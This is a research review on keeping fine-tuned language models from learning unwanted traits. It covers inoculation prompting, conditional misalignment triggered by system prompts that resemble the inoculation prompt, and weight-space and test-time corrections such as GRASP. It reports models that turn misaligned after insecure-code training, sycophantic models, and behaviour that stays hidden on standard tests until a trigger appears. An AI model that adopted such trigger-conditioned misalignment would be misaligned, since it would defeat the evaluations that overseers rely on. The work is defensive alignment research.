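In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the misalignment on three datasets, though the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

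Tan and colleagues suggest that the inoculation prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. In one test, they taught a model to associate a name with writing in capitals. An inoculation prompt that relied on this association worked only after the model had learned it.

This is similar to the product of experts, in which the main model learns little from an example that the bias-only model already predicts. Both methods add something that accounts for the artefact during training and remove it at test time. But the bias-only model is separate and frozen, whereas the prompt acts through the same network that is being trained. That network could still learn to show the behaviour whenever a similar prompt appears.

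### Behaviour that returns with the right prompt

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models gave good answers to the standard questions but harmful ones when a system prompt resembled the inoculation prompt. Some harmless prompts had this effect, and so did some that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the behaviour when their internal representations are closer to that of the inoculation prompt.

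The problem also affects the simpler remedy of adding good data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the share rose to 22.3% when they used a system prompt to request answers in the form of a Python string. Fine-tuning first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations left a similar weakness.

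Good examples contradict an artefact only if they otherwise resemble the bad ones. Ordinary conversations look nothing like code, so a model can fit both by behaving differently in each. The same can happen with closely matched data if one cue still separates the good examples from the bad. When the researchers mixed poisonous fish recipes with safe recipes for other dishes, the model gave misaligned answers only to questions about fishing or the sea.

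Dubiński and colleagues still consider the methods useful because they make harmful answers less common even when the trigger is present. Models trained with inoculation gave fewer of these answers when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning, but they still gave some.

In Wichers and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Two of six models also became more willing to misbehave on request, and early results suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

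Two later methods try to make inoculation more reliable. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small set of added weights. It reports that prompts often fail to bring out the trait they are meant to absorb, perhaps because the original model refuses harmful requests. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the prompt more selectively. When prompts did not ask for the unwanted trait, models trained this way showed less of it than models trained with standard inoculation in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33.

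### Removing one direction from the update

Inoculation requires someone to describe the behaviour in advance. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to avoid this requirement with a method called GRASP. It uses LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that limits the changes to each weight matrix to a few directions.

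The idea is that a persona is the same in every example, while the task varies. Suppose that each of 100 examples pushes the weights one unit in a shared direction and one unit in one of 20 task directions. If the task directions are equally common, the total is 100 units in the shared direction and only 5 in each of the others. GRASP works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
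2. Write the change to each weight matrix as a sum of simple changes, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again, removing the largest direction from the gradient $g$ at every step:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, u_1 v_1^\top\rangle\, u_1 v_1^\top$$

Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ measures how much of $g$ lies along that direction.

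The table gives results for a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write insecure code. A good method keeps that skill but prevents misaligned answers to general questions. The comparison methods used labels to find the directions linked to misalignment.

| Training | Misaligned answers, coherent ones only | Insecure code on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Labelled directions removed from activations | 0.5% | 84.8% |
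| Labelled direction removed from gradients, one pass | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction removed from gradients, two passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

On a smaller model trained with bad medical advice, GRASP lowered misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5% and left performance on the medical task unchanged. A third experiment used financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning posts. The average probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with standard training and to 0.397 with GRASP. The financial answers scored 0.99 out of 5 with GRASP and 0.77 with standard training, both worse than the original model's 1.69.

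GRASP resembles methods that erase features, such as LEACE, but it changes what the model learns, not what it already represents, so any legitimate uses the original model has for the feature can remain. Like the methods for unknown artefacts, GRASP relies on an assumption about which part of training reflects the artefact. The proof requires that the artefact pushes in a consistent direction, that it pushes more strongly than the task, and that the task is varied. If the task is narrow or the artefact is weak, the largest direction may come from the task, and GRASP would then remove that instead of the artefact. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that plausibly met these conditions.

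### Repairs after training

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, use the same decomposition of $\Delta W$ but do the opposite. They fine-tune all the weights, then keep the largest 5% to 20% of the directions and delete the rest, with no further training. They tested three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments, MNLI, FEVER and Quora Question Pairs. The accuracy gap between examples that fit the artefact and those that contradict it shrank by 23% to 68%, and overall accuracy fell by less than two points.

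GRASP finds the artefact in the largest direction, while Sun and Troitskii place it among the smaller ones. Both may be right about their own data, since a persona affects every training answer, whereas word overlap helps with only some NLI pairs and may have a weaker effect. The fine-tuning method could also matter, since Sun and Troitskii did not get the same improvement with LoRA.

A boundary case from Sun and Troitskii supports the first explanation. They added a marker to every negative film review in the training data and to no positive ones. Deleting the smaller directions then raised accuracy from 51% to 87%, but only by moving the model back towards the original, which had never learned the marker, and not by separating the artefact from the task. They accept that a partial return to the original model may also explain some of the gains on the four natural datasets.

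The deletion needs no group labels, but choosing how much to delete does. The result reported for each model and dataset is the largest reduction in the gap with an accuracy loss of under two points, measured on data balanced by group.

A further option leaves the weights alone. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit each test input so that the artefact takes every possible value, and average the model's predictions:

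$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s\, p\big(y=1 \mid x \text{ edited to have artefact } s\big)$$

where the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. In one task, the model judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and the prompt ends with the user's opinion. Suppose that, judged on content alone, solution A is more likely to be correct than solution B, but the user calls A wrong and B right. A sycophantic model may rank B higher. Averaging over the same set of opinions for both solutions restores the correct order, provided that an opinion shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every solution.

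Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six models on data in which the artefact strongly predicted the label, then reversed the relationship in the test data. The models learned to predict either the whole text or only the label. The second task was to tell attorneys from paralegals, with gender as the artefact. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where random guessing scores 0.5. Its middle row is for a version that uses unlabelled test data to choose the weights.

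| Method | Mathematics, whole text | Mathematics, label only | Occupation, whole text | Occupation, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.271 | 0.378 |
| Averaging over edits | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.930 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.791 | 0.938 | 0.945 |

On occupations, averaging did about as well as balanced training data. On mathematics, it did better in one setting and clearly worse in the other, where its probabilities were also less accurate (an average calibration error of 0.155, compared with 0.066).

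Counterfactual augmentation would add these same edits to the training data, but here they are made at test time. This requires no labelled data or access to the weights, but someone must know the artefact and all its possible values, and every input requires several predictions. Changing a stated opinion is easy, but changing the gender in a biography required another language model. The experiments cover only yes-or-no decisions. A reward model's scores could be averaged in a similar way, but there is no obvious way to average several free-text answers.
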